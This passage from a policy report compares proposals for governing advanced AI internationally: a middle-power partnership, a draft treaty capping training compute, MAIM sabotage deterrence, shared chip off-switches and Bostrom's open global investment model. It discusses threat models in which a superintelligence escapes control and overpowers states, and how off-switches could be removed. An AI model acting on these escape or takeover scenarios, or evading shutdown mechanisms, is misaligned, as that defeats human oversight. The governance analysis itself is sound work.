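These terms suit a laboratory with no secrets. CERN's convention rules out military work and requires the laboratory to publish its results or make them generally available, so a government that seized the site would gain accelerators but little secret knowledge. Neither rule would fit the partnership that Abecassis and colleagues propose, because they want it to strengthen members' armed forces and expect its most valuable knowledge to be trade secrets.

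Airbus is closer in its commercial aims. An op-ed in the Taipei Times (2025) proposes an "Airbus for AI" that would train and give away open-source models. According to Airbus' *Information Notice 2026* (2026), the French and German states each held 11% of the company at the end of 2025, Spain held 4%, and the other 74% traded freely. Eleven of the twelve directors were independent. France and Germany keep some influence through security agreements, which the board must consider when it proposes directors, according to an earlier Airbus filing.

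The governments thus gave up running the company, and also gave up keeping all the work at home. Airbus has major plants in France, Germany, Spain and Britain, and its British factories make wings for aircraft assembled in other countries. Each country gets jobs, but none can easily build an airliner alone. Public launch loans also drew the governments into a long dispute with the United States at the World Trade Organization, which Airbus said was moving towards a settlement in 2021.

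Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) contrasts Airbus with Gaia-X, a European attempt to federate cloud services. Airbus had a balance sheet, customers with binding orders and clear responsibility for delivery. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital and no product that any one party was responsible for. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

### Money and chips

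Abecassis and colleagues estimate the cost of staying at the frontier by extending past growth, at 2.4 times a year for training runs and 1.9 times for computing clusters:

| Projected cost, $ billion | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading cluster | 3 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Each figure covers one run or one cluster, while a leading laboratory may need several a year as well as constant experiments. The paper calls for caution and cites much higher forecasts, including one by Anthropic's chief executive that a training run would cost $5–10 billion by 2026.

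Spending in 2026 suggests that the table's figures are too low to use for a budget. According to Leicht, Anthropic pays xAI $1.25 billion a month to rent one cluster, so five months' rent exceeds the projected price of a leading cluster. Brookings expects five American technology companies to invest more than $700 billion during the year. Much of that investment will go toward serving billions of users, which a partnership would not need to do at first, but the gap is still very large.

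Europe's contribution has shrunk. The EU first spoke of €20 billion for its AI gigafactories. In July 2026 it opened a tender for up to seven of them with at most €10 billion of public money, hoping to attract €20 billion from private investors. Brookings does not expect the first gigafactory to operate until about mid-2028, although the partnership's planners had counted on 2027.

Even a well-funded partnership would run on American-designed chips. Abecassis and colleagues assume in their notes that it would keep access to this hardware, and add that reducing the dependence would take separate investment in semiconductors. Losing access to chips would take effect more slowly than losing access to a model, because installed processors keep working. But Petropoulos and colleagues put the average life of an AI chip at four years, and a project that could not buy new chips would fall behind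 well before its old ones wore out.

### The price of a full attempt

Leicht estimates that a serious project would cost about $500 billion over four years. He warns that his figures could be far off and claims only that they are the right order of magnitude.

| Item | $ billion |
|---|---|
| About 3 million chips and secure data centres | 275–300 |
| Rented computing and repurposed public supercomputers | 25 |
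| Energy and grid improvements | 13 |
| Buying existing AI companies | 25 |
| Staff | 65 |
| Access to foreign AI coding agents | 3 |
| Subsidies and payments to keep public support | 80 |

Leicht's plan would cost roughly nine times as much per year as "CERN for AI", which has a proposed budget of €30–35 billion over three years. Leicht hopes to deploy a frontier model about two years after launch, whereas the web edition of the Centre for Future Generations' *Building CERN for AI* proposes an institution that could "one day" advance the most capable systems, even if it does not do so at the start.

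Leicht thinks it would be a waste to build a system that trails the best models. If Washington withholds those models, he argues, a weaker system will not protect anyone, and if Washington shares them, importing them is cheaper. But this leaves out cases where a supplier cuts access for a few weeks or restricts only some uses. An older model could then keep a hospital or power grid running. Leicht accepts that such models are useful where frontier capability does not matter.

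His coalition would begin with the EU, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan or South Korea would reliably join, because Washington could offer each of them data centres and exemptions from export controls. To discourage defection, members would commit most of their money, talent and infrastructure in advance and could not withdraw their equity early. These terms protect the project but make leaving expensive for a government that no longer trusts its partners.

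To keep receiving chips, the coalition would threaten to withhold things that American chipmaking needs, above all the Dutch lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Leicht expects Nvidia, which would suffer from such a stoppage, to lobby Washington on the project's behalf. He calls this a highly risky bet because it uses most of the coalition's bargaining power on one project. The coalition would also need the Netherlands and Germany, which the American-led plan would include as founders.

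He ends by saying that none of this will happen in the real world, so readers may take his essay either as a plan or as proof that the plan is hopeless.

### Preserving choice without self-sufficiency

Brookings proposes a more modest aim, which it calls "modular sovereignty". Middle powers would keep enough capacity of their own and enough freedom to switch suppliers that no single dependency could force them into political obedience. They would share large training runs, testing and computing infrastructure, but keep control of applications at home. They would also continue to use American and Chinese technology where it was safe and cheap.

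The partners would concentrate on industrial AI in hospitals, railways, ports and power grids, where buyers care which country's law governs the operator. Governments could create the market through their own purchasing, since EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods, services and works a year. China, which installed 54% of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, would be a strong rival. The partnership could start with Noetra, a Japanese company that is developing models for robots and has investment from 44 firms and organisations. Noetra's planned cluster would use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so it would remain exposed to American export rules.

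To reduce that exposure, Brookings recommends stockpiling chips, using several suppliers and choosing software that can move between machines. It advises against using Europe's and Asia's place in the supply chain as a threat, because that would invite the confrontation middle powers want to avoid. Leicht's approach offers more protection if the threat works, but Brookings' measures would still help somewhat even if Washington ignored every protest.

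Brookings estimates that even the modest option would cost several hundred billion dollars over several years, far more than existing European and national funds can supply. It may also face American pressure. Reuters found a draft letter in which the State Department tells countries that membership of Pax Silica, a US-led supply-chain initiative, is incompatible with "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflict with Washington's. Reuters could not establish whether the department would send it.

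Modular sovereignty leaves its members weak if frontier AI proves decisive. But if older and specialised models remain good enough for most public services, it gives them much of the useful independence without requiring the partnership to win the race to build frontier AI.

### Guarantees against fellow members

A state can co-own the partnership's systems without controlling the machines they run on. There would be fewer core sites than members, and most states would host none. Abecassis and colleagues warn that a foreign provider with physical access to computing equipment could tamper with models, expose data or cut off the service. A partner that hosts a core site could do the same. After an election or in a war, its government could send in police, seize the model weights and keep the staff from leaving.

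The Airbus model offers less protection for AI than it seems to, because a country that seized a data centre holding the complete weights would have a working model, while one that seized an Airbus plant would have only parts of a plane. The host might also have more votes under the plan in "CERN for AI", where Petropoulos and colleagues suggest that host countries could pay more and that votes could depend partly on investment.

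Leicht would spread the project over several cities so that no one jurisdiction holds too much of it. Distributed training could also help. France's supercomputing agency and the University of Bristol are working on methods that let national centres train a shared model while each keeps its own data. The "Airbus for AI" proposal would publish the weights, giving every member a copy that no host could take back, but also giving one to every rival. Expelling a host that had already taken the site would do little, since the host would lose its vote but keep the machines.

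## An agreement that limits AI before any joint project

In both the American-led coalition and the middle-power partnership, states build advanced AI together and then need protection from whoever controls it. Under a limits agreement, states would postpone building it. Supporters argue that superintelligence would threaten every state's sovereignty no matter who built it, so the best guarantee a government can get is an agreement that nobody will build it yet.

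### Why a ban might protect every state

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, made this case in the online magazine Persuasion in June 2026. International security rests on the assumption that humans control the most dangerous weapons. A superintelligent system would pursue its own objectives and could overpower a country's security forces. Miotti doubts that developers can prevent this, because they grow AI systems from data instead of programming them line by line, and AI capabilities are improving much faster than research on controlling AI. The state that built such a system would therefore lose control of its affairs along with everyone else. He concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, developing superintelligence. He wrote in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it* in September that superintelligence would undermine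 "the sovereignty of every nation, America included".

If he is right, the guarantees in a joint project lose much of their value. Weighted votes, divided model weights and rules for host countries restrain governments and staff, but they would do little against an AI system that could overpower the institution applying them.

Many states have reason to want a ban on superintelligence even if they expect its builder to keep control of it, because the builder would then gain a decisive strategic advantage. According to *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a paper from ControlAI and the AI safety organisation Conjecture, a country that cannot compete can only ally itself with a superpower and hope that the superpower still respects its sovereignty after winning. The paper calls this the "Vassal's Wager". A country such as Norway or Chile therefore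 risks its independence whether or not the builder keeps control. The United States and China might each expect to win, so the case for a ban will persuade them only if they take the loss of control seriously.

Experts disagree about how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which 38% gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform people at every task. The paper treats even a 10% chance as unacceptable. A government could accept that estimate and still be more afraid of a rival's lead in AI.

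Miotti proposes that countries ban superintelligence at home and use export controls, sanctions and intelligence cooperation against anyone who tries to build it elsewhere. He thinks they could enforce this because the most advanced chips come almost entirely from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which depends on lithography machines from one Dutch company, ASML. Better algorithms and smaller chips could remove that advantage within a few years. He also points out that nobody has used a nuclear weapon in a conflict since 1945. But nonproliferation efforts did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel or North Korea from acquiring nuclear weapons, as Scher and colleagues note, and on Miotti's premises a single superintelligence would be enough for disaster.

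The idea has some political support. In September 2026 the British MP Alex Sobel introduced a bill to ban superintelligence and require the government to seek an international agreement. More than 70 members of parliament and peers urged the prime minister to back such a law. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced similar legislation, and Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports further demands from members of Congress for a ban. The Jakarta Post's *AI regulation is becoming a question of national security* (2026) argues that governments become more willing to accept economic costs once they treat AI as a security matter.

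Miotti wants "a coalition of strong countries", rather than a global regulator, to make sure nobody else builds superintelligence. The coalition would protect weaker states without giving them a say.

### What the draft treaty forbids and allows

Draft treaties of this kind go back at least to 2023, when *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* proposed a moratorium based partly on nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The draft by Scher and colleagues, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is much more detailed. It defines superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Nobody can reliably predict what a model can do before it is trained, so the draft limits computing power instead. It presumes that anyone who breaks these limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues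 describe their numbers as guesses that need further study.

| Activity | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| New training runs above 10^24 FLOP | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars |
| Further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP | Banned |
| Training runs between 10^22 FLOP and the ban | Allowed with approved techniques and the written consent of American and Chinese inspectors |
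| Training runs below 10^22 FLOP | Unrestricted |
| Groups of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s | Allowed only in declared, monitored facilities |
| Research on stronger general AI or more efficient AI chips | Controlled or prohibited |
| Running existing models, and research on specific applications | Allowed |

Scher and colleagues' main limit on training computation is a thousandth of the one in Forethought's treaty for an American-led coalition. Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the lower limit by mid-2025, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which used about three times as much computation as it allows. Scher and colleagues' agreement would therefore stop new general-purpose models well short of superintelligence, whereas Miotti promises that AI development for defence and economic competitiveness would continue. Scher and colleagues want a wide margin because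 nobody knows how much training is dangerous.

The agreement restricts research because better algorithms would weaken the cap on training computation. The computation needed to reach a given level of capability has been falling by a factor of three each year. At that rate, two years from now a developer could match a model trained today with 10^24 operations using about a ninth of the computation, and ordinary consumer computers might eventually be enough to train dangerous systems.

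Members would keep the AI they already use, including models trained above the limit. Companies could still own their chips, even if they had to move them to a monitored site. Work on drug discovery, climate modelling or robots for particular tasks could continue. But the draft gives members no right to use a model that someone else trained, so a ministry that relies on an American service would have no more protection against being cut off than it has now.

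Letting everyone keep existing models also preserves the lead of the countries that own the best ones. When Scher and colleagues wrote, the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough for their use to bring superintelligence much closer. In April 2026 the American company Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it could carry out cyberattacks. Miotti, writing in Persuasion, quotes the head of US Cyber Command as saying that Mythos broke into almost all of "our classified systems" within hours. If the treaty took effect now, the United States could keep Mythos while most other members would be forbidden to train an equivalent. Scher and colleagues accept that once models are dangerous to run, an agreement must control their use as well as their training, which would require more invasive measures.

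### Members, non-members and disputes

The United States and China would start the agreement and bring in as many other countries as possible. Scher and colleagues expect nearly all states to follow because of the two powers' influence. States that join might be offered security and access to AI infrastructure, and some that hold out might face sanctions.

Members could normally buy AI chips from one another. Buying chipmaking equipment would require approval from the Executive Council, the agreement's leading body, because a country might build up a chip industry and then leave. Non-members would normally get neither. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries over the internet, but under the proposal the coalition could withdraw that access too. The proposal presents permission to own chips as an incentive to join, but for a country that imports all its chips, the rule works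 more like a penalty for refusing.

MIRI argues elsewhere that the agreement could work even if some countries don't join, because a coalition that controls advanced chips, chip factories and cloud services could deter and detect projects outside it. This answers the objection that one holdout would ruin a ban, but it also means the coalition doesn't need most smaller states to sign.

Taiwan could not easily sign, although it makes most of the world's AI chips. Scher and colleagues suggest following the nuclear precedent, in which Taiwan is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but says it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and allows international inspections. This arrangement would give Taiwan the duties of a member without a formal role in decisions.

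If one member suspects another of cheating, it notifies that member, the council and the head of the technical staff. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If this doesn't resolve the complaint, the accuser can ask the council to step in. The council can order closer monitoring, make the offender give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend what the draft calls *protective actions*, which range from cyber sabotage to military strikes on data centres.

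A member may also take such action without the council's approval if it has credible evidence that someone is building superintelligence. The draft calls this a last resort and forbids using it to seize territory or change a government. The council reviews the action afterwards. Other members promise not to retaliate as long as the action is measured and follows these rules. The cited precedents include the Israeli and American air strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. A government that doubts it could stop such a strike on its own territory would be promising in advance not to retaliate against one that met the treaty's terms.

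### Two governments on the council

The Executive Council would begin with two members, the United States and China. It would set policy and the budget, appoint the head of the technical staff, approve special inspections and have the power to amend the treaty. Its decisions would require consensus, and each member could veto changes proposed by the technical staff. The council could invite other states to join its discussions, but they would not get a vote. A review conference every three years would be open to everyone.

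The cap binds the United States and China as much as any other member, which makes the draft more equal than the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which let five states keep nuclear weapons. But the two powers would have more control over how the rules are applied. If Portugal wanted to train a medium-sized model for its own language, it would need approval from both an American and a Chinese inspector. And since the council acts by consensus, the United States or China could apparently block a finding that it had broken the treaty. The two powers would rely on their own intelligence services to check each other, which few other members could do.

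Scher and colleagues give two reasons for this arrangement. First, AI changes quickly, so the agreement must be able to adapt, which is easier if few governments have to approve a change. Second, the United States and China lead in AI, so no agreement can work unless both want it. If the United States paused alone, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. Scher and colleagues allow for more council members, especially states with significant power or particular influence over AI development. But MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says the council will consist of the two countries "initially and perhaps ultimately".

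The need for speed justifies letting the head of the technical staff change a computing limit immediately for 30 days when delay would be dangerous, but it does not justify letting two governments add permanent duties for all the others. The accompanying commentary says that major revisions need substantial support from the parties, but the treaty text requires only the council's consensus.

An earlier draft, If Anyone Builds It's *Article III*, from the website of a 2025 book on the dangers of superintelligence, gave smaller states more power. A conference of all parties would have set policy, overseen the budget and elected the council. A smaller member could ask for that arrangement again, together with other changes:

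| Under the draft by Scher and colleagues | A smaller member could ask for |
|---|---|
| The United States and China control the council | Some council seats elected by all members |
| The council alone adopts amendments | No new duties without the member's own consent |
| American and Chinese inspectors can each refuse a training run | A decision by neutral inspectors within a fixed time |
| The council reviews protective actions after they happen | An independent ruling before any use of force against a member, except in an emergency |
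| Only the preamble mentions preserving the benefits of AI | A binding right to buy existing AI services |

These requests leave the cap intact and still allow quick technical changes. Whether a state could obtain them depends on what it has to offer. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea has major producers of the memory used in AI chips, so either might win a council seat. Countries without such industries would have to negotiate as a group before the treaty was complete. Until then, the rivalry between the United States and China could give them some protection, since each could veto proposals aimed at its own friends, but this would not help if the two powers agreed.

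### From a freeze to a single project

Scher and colleagues intend the freeze to be temporary, though it might last decades. They suggest several conditions for lifting it, including a safety research field with years of proven success, expert agreement on methods for making superintelligence safe, and strong controls on misuse. They also suggest that countries first create a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. World leaders might add conditions on unemployment or the concentration of power.

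A freeze would let states negotiate the rules of such a project before anyone had a decisive lead, whereas Forethought's plan could leave its permanent rules until after AGI arrives. But the draft by Scher and colleagues does not specify who would own or govern the later project. Because the council controls amendments, the United States and China could settle those terms between themselves.

In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) examines a joint project as a condition for relaxing the limits. Like Forethought, he expects a single project to ease the race between companies, and he thinks it could also make AI development more democratic. He assumes the original limits would still apply to everyone outside the project, so no state could build a rival system. He warns that a successful project could become powerful compared with any one signatory, which is one reason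 he rates the condition low for preserving sovereignty.

He adds that governments may hesitate to create such an institution, so if the treaty made it a condition for ending the freeze, the freeze might never end. If the treaty also required a particular country to take part, that country could prolong the freeze by staying out.

A state that accepts the limits now may therefore later face the only legal developer of frontier AI, having given up the right to build its own. It would be safer to settle the project's voting rules, access rights and limits on power in the original treaty, or at least to require every member's consent before the project begins. Members would have more bargaining power during the freeze than after the project had succeeded.

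### The technology that states would give up

Many governments want advanced AI because they value their independence. *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026), a Chatham House paper, argues for "sovereign AI" strategies, which a ban would limit. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, a reply to Miotti, argues that hampering AI could block tools for making vaccines or coping with climate change, and describes the feared takeover as a science-fiction scenario.

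Mid-sized countries would lose something under the treaty, as well as the superpowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that 1,000 H100 chips could complete a training run of 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days. Many mid-sized countries could already manage that, and the treaty would take that ability away.

Supporters reply that a state gives up this freedom in exchange for the same restraint from everyone else. If the leaders also stop, a country that cannot keep pace no longer risks falling further behind. Within the lower limits, it could still adapt open models to its own needs, as Stauffacher recommends. An AI system that nobody can control would also add nothing to national independence. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the British peer Hunt warns that even the military powers could lose control of the armed systems in which they embed AI, which would serve no nation.

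This reply is strong for a state that would never have built superintelligence, because such a state gives up some useful models and avoids living under whoever wins the race. It is weaker for a state that expects to win and keep control. That state would give up enormous power and might doubt that its rivals had stopped. Raus (2026), in *It Wouldn't Be Intelligent to Ban AI Superintelligence*, argues that China would be unlikely to comply and that a domestic ban would leave the United States exposed while Chinese companies continued. The second point is a stronger objection to a ban by one country than to a treaty that binds both and includes inspections.

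In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht sees no way that Washington would let another country dictate its AI policy. He expects it to insist on "absolute sovereignty over domestic development" and thinks that supporters of a ban must explain how they would overcome that insistence. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will is missing and suggest beginning with declarations, secure lines of communication and advance notice of large training runs. The direct channel for AI incidents that Washington and Beijing announced in September resembles one of those early steps, but neither government has agreed to stop training larger models.

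## Deterrence or shareholding in place of a joint project

In both the American-led coalition and the limits agreement, a smaller state depends on a governing body that other states dominate. A government that distrusts every such body could instead rely on deterrence, meaning its own ability to stop whatever its rivals are building. Or it could buy shares in the companies that build AGI and rely on property law to protect its stake.

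### Mutual assured AI malfunction

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology entrepreneur Alexandr Wang, makes the best-known case for deterrence. It predicts that a major power would sabotage a rival's AI project before the rival could turn its lead into dominance. The sabotage could range from covert tampering with a training run to physical damage to a data centre. Since every government can foresee this, none should dare to bid openly for a monopoly. The paper calls this condition *mutual assured AI malfunction* (MAIM) and argues that the world is already close to it.

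In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) defend the reasoning behind deterrence. They argue that a state that alone had superintelligence could invent weapons much faster than anyone else and might undermine other countries' nuclear deterrents. Its rivals could not trust a promise to use the technology peacefully, but they could interfere with its AI development. Frontier data centres are hard to put underground because they are so large and give off so much heat. Most laboratories have lax security, and a powerful state could block supplies of the best AI hardware for months or years. Fixing these weaknesses would leave a developer with less time and money for research.

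The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which neither nuclear superpower attacks because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, one state disrupts another's project before it succeeds, rather than retaliating afterwards. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American action against Iran's nuclear programme. The prospect of sabotage deters even if the victim would not know who was responsible.

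The main red line is an *intelligence recursion*, in which AI systems carry out AI research entirely on their own. To keep the threat from causing a war, states would tell each other how they would respond to each activity, starting with mild responses. They would build data centres far from cities and avoid protecting them so heavily that rivals took it as a bid for dominance. They would rely on spying at first and could add agreed inspections later. Hendrycks and Khoja hope this arrangement would hold for some years, until states could move to one they could verify better.

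Deterrence appeals to a state with strong intelligence and cyber forces because the state's safety does not depend on anyone's vote or promise. In return, the state must leave its own most valuable computers open to foreign attack. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for keeping chips, model weights and AI services away from terrorists and rogue states, which is harder if projects stay open to rivals' spies. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that weak security helps rivals watch each other, but that security must still be good enough to stop others from stealing model weights.

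### Off-switches in many hands

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, would give more states the power to intervene. An International Organization Controlling Compute Resources would gather most frontier compute into a few monitored sites, beginning with today's largest training centres. AI research that uses more than a set amount of compute could take place only at these sites, and the limit would fall as algorithms improved. The organisation would build advanced models, and members would run them on its machines for approved uses.

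This would still be a joint project, but its members would not have to trust its leaders. The executive would resemble the High Authority of the European Coal and Steel Community, which six countries set up in the early 1950s to run those industries together. It could act quickly, but a parliament could dismiss it. A large enough minority of member states could also pause AI development against the executive's wishes.

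The responses to a violation rise in steps:

| Who acts | Response | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation | Cut the offender off from the most advanced models | A small share of the members' votes |
| The organisation | Cut it off from all advanced models | A larger share |
| The organisation | Reduce its access to computing in general | Broad agreement |
| Members together | Switch off the chips remotely | About 30% of members, though the threshold could be higher |
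| One state alone | Attack the computing site, for example with missiles | Its own weapons, and no vote |

The low threshold for the off-switch is meant to stop a few powerful allies from shielding an offender, as Russia did when it vetoed UN action over Syria's chemical weapons. The last step would let states disable the organisation's own sites if a faction captured it. Those sites would be in remote areas to limit casualties.

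The steps do not fit together well, because the organisation needs broad agreement to reduce a member's computing, yet 30% of members could switch off the chips altogether. In a ten-member regime, three governments could stop a dangerous project, but they could also stop the machines that another member's banks and hospitals relied on. The strategy therefore eases the fear of domination but adds to the fear of being cut off, especially since so few sites would serve everyone. A higher threshold would make abuse harder, but it would also help a bloc protect one of its members.

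Under the strategy, middle powers would press the leading states to join. France, Britain and other European states would announce in advance, without setting exact thresholds, that they regarded AGI development outside a cooperative framework as a threat. If warnings failed, they could move from trade restrictions to cyberattacks and sabotage and, as a last resort, to missile strikes on data centres, including American ones. One argument that this would not start a nuclear war is that Ukraine has struck targets inside Russia without provoking a nuclear response. The comparison is weak, because Russia had already invaded Ukraine, whereas a French strike on the United States would begin a conflict between allies. The proposal leaves open whether the overall approach would do more good than harm.

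### False alarms, escalation and hidden sites

Deterrence works only if governments can tell a bid for dominance from ordinary business. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the example of China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud service. The United States might mistake this for a race to superintelligence and attack. It could also miss a real breakthrough, because chips and data centres are easier to see than a better algorithm. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior American officials with a model that cost much less to develop than comparable American ones.

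Arnold thinks these uncertainties could make each other worse. If each side expects the other to attack at signs of progress, each has a reason to attack first. Spying may also raise tension, since an agent checking a rival's progress can steal its methods at the same time.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that these dangers come from the race to superintelligence and would exist without MAIM. Frightened governments with poor intelligence would be tempted to attack anyway, and clear warnings should make mistakes less likely. This is a fair answer to a critic whose alternative is an unregulated race, but it is less convincing against a limits agreement with inspections, because inspectors could establish much of what spies would have to guess. Hendrycks and Khoja want inspections too, and see deterrence as the pressure that would make states accept them.

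Critics also doubt that the threat would deter anyone. Iskander Rehman and his colleagues at the research organisation RAND point out that a state which gives up its AI project in response to a threat loses about as much as a state whose project is sabotaged, so it may as well continue and hope the attack fails. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the state would have to spend heavily on protection and might choose safer methods to avoid provoking its rivals. If it ignored every warning, its rivals would at least know its intentions. This defends MAIM as a way to slow a determined state, which is a weaker guarantee than stopping it.

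Deterrence depends heavily on timing. David Abecassis, a co-author of the draft limits agreement, argues that an intelligence recursion could run its course in days or weeks, too fast for rivals to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, and that states could set earlier red lines if they could monitor each other better. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* accepts that states will respond, but finds the red lines unclear and hard to monitor, and doubts that sabotage could stop a rival's progress.

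A government must also believe the danger is real before a warning can restrain it. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes deterrence conditional on the main powers sharing the belief that pushing ahead carries a substantial risk of sabotage or military escalation. The paper says the arrangement is likely to be temporary, since hardware and algorithms will keep improving, but notes that deterrence could give safety research more time and that an open race also makes escalation more likely.

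The Multi-Sovereign strategy is meant to solve the visibility problem by concentrating chips at a few sites. Factories that make advanced chips are rare and hard to hide, so the organisation could track new chips from the factory to an approved site. It would still have to find the chips that companies and governments already own. According to the proposal, better algorithms and later improvements to trained models may increase what a fixed set of chips can do about tenfold a year. At that rate, a hidden site with a hundredth of a leading cluster's computing power could match the cluster's present performance in two years. The hidden site would probably stay behind while the official project kept advancing, but it could catch up during a long pause.

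A mistake would also harm third countries, as the strikes on Gulf data centres in June 2026 harmed neighbouring states. Putting data centres in the desert would save lives in such an attack, but it would not prevent outages at the banks and payment systems that rely on them. Hendrycks and Khoja also warn that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. Russia has that option because it has a large arsenal, which most states with weak AI programmes lack.

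### Shares in AGI companies

The philosopher Nick Bostrom starts from companies. In the *open global investment* model, one or more corporations develop AGI, and people and governments around the world buy shares in them. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, gives the model five parts:

- wide international shareholding
- measures that make it harder for a government to seize the company
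- stronger corporate governance than usual
- government rules for responsible development, or a partnership between the company and the state
- further international agreements, as far as they are desirable and feasible

Bostrom's main example is a single publicly traded American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Foreign governments, including China's, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The US government could help the company by subsidizing it or by holding back its competitors. The model also works with several companies, which is closer to the present situation, and Bostrom does not choose between the two versions. Forethought's American-led coalition would also sell equity, but only states could vote.

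He claims that this would be quicker than creating a new international body, because corporate law already exists, private investors could provide most of the money, and nobody would have to wait for a treaty. Many firms in the AI supply chain already have shareholders around the world. The companies' owners and staff would also resist this plan less than a government takeover. A company might also find it easier to keep secrets than an international laboratory with staff from many countries.

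Incentives matter just as much to Bostrom's case. Influential people who own shares would have a personal reason to oppose nationalisation. Rival powers would expect some profits and hold some votes, so they might race less hard or be less inclined to sabotage the leader. Bostrom does not expect this to make China give up its own projects today, but he thinks it might be decisive if it became overwhelmingly clear that racing was extremely dangerous.

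He also argues that shareholding would be fairer than an AGI project run by the US government, which would exclude 95.8% of the world's people. He compares the two using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to almost 1, when one person has everything. Even if every American had an equal stake in a national project, the global coefficient would be about 0.96. He estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership.

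Those figures describe ownership, and votes could be much more concentrated. Bostrom illustrates how a company might separate profits from control with three classes of shares, which carry one, ten and 1,000 votes each. If founders held 1% of the company's shares, all in the top class, and everyone else held one-vote shares, the founders would have 91% of the votes. A foreign government with 20% of the shares, the most that Bostrom's example allows, would have less than 2%. He says that the numbers are only illustrative and that voting rights should ideally be spread widely. But he also suggests that the top class might go to founders and that Washington could use the right to buy such shares as a bargaining chip.

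### If the host seizes the company or keeps its products at home

Bostrom accepts that the host government of a successful AGI company would be tempted to take it over and could cite national security as a reason. He proposes that the United States promise, preferably in laws and treaties, not to nationalise the company, impose punitive taxes or force foreigners to sell their shares. Investors would have to ask why the United States would still keep its word if it became far stronger, as they would with any state that might soon gain that much power.

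The other protections he proposes depend less on goodwill. The company could hold some intellectual property through overseas subsidiaries and keep data centres and copies of the model weights in several countries. A host country that seized the company would then not get everything, and as a last resort other governments could take over the assets on their own soil.

He also suggests a shared off-switch. Each of several countries would hold a cryptographic key for sending regular signals to the American data centres, which would run only while enough signals arrived. With nine countries and a minimum of four signals, any six could halt the machines by withholding their signals, but five could not. Investors could then jointly threaten a shutdown without any one country having a veto. The protection would last only as long as American engineers, who would have possession of the machines,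 could not remove the switch.

A foreign shareholder could keep its shares in an AI developer and still lose access to the developer's AI, which it may need most. The US export-control order of June 2026 took a model offline, and owning a few shares in the developer would not have restored allies' access. Bostrom concedes that the host country may restrict AI sales abroad, and that rivals may therefore build their own systems even if they trust the host to respect property. He replies that they would be worse off under a national project, which would give them neither profits nor votes. If states wanted stronger assurances, he would allow them to add arms-control agreements or non-aggression pacts.

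Readers on the forum LessWrong, which republished the paper in August 2025, questioned Bostrom about who would control the technology. One argued that insiders could shape a superintelligent system to favour themselves over other shareholders. Bostrom answered that officials can misuse their positions too, and that his model gives two parties the power to stop a dangerous project. The company can refuse to build a system and the host government can forbid it, whereas in a national project only the government decides. The extra veto is an advantage, but a foreign government holds neither veto, and the company and host government could agree on something that harms it.

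Another reader objected that early investors might receive an enormous windfall. Bostrom said that governments could tax it, for instance by adding ten percentage points to the rate on personal incomes above $1 trillion, as long as the total rate stayed well short of confiscation. A host can tax its own companies. Other countries could tax their own residents' dividends and gains, but by default the host would collect most of the tax revenue from the company's profits.

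A third reader doubted that the model would work in China, where investors have weaker legal protection. Bostrom replied that a Chinese version would by definition give foreign investors reasonably reliable assurances, so the objection affects how likely such a version is, not how desirable. The same reply applies to the United States. If the definition includes secure property rights, the model cannot be used to show that those rights would survive the arrival of AGI. Bostrom presents the model as an option to compare with others, mainly for the period before full superintelligence, and says he could easily come to favour another approach.

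Bostrom considers whether the gains could be so vast that even a tiny share would satisfy anyone. He notes that many people and states also care about their position relative to others, a concern that no amount of wealth can satisfy. Independence also depends on relative position, since a country could become a hundred times richer and still have to obey a neighbour whose power had grown much more.

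### A state with no arsenal and little capital

| | What a state must bring | What a poor state could get |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual assured AI malfunction | Spies, cyber forces or missiles able to stop a major power's project | Safety only while the strong powers check one another |
| Multi-Sovereign strategy | Membership and acceptance of shared sites | A vote on the off-switch and use of the shared models |
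| Open global investment | Money | A small return and very few votes |

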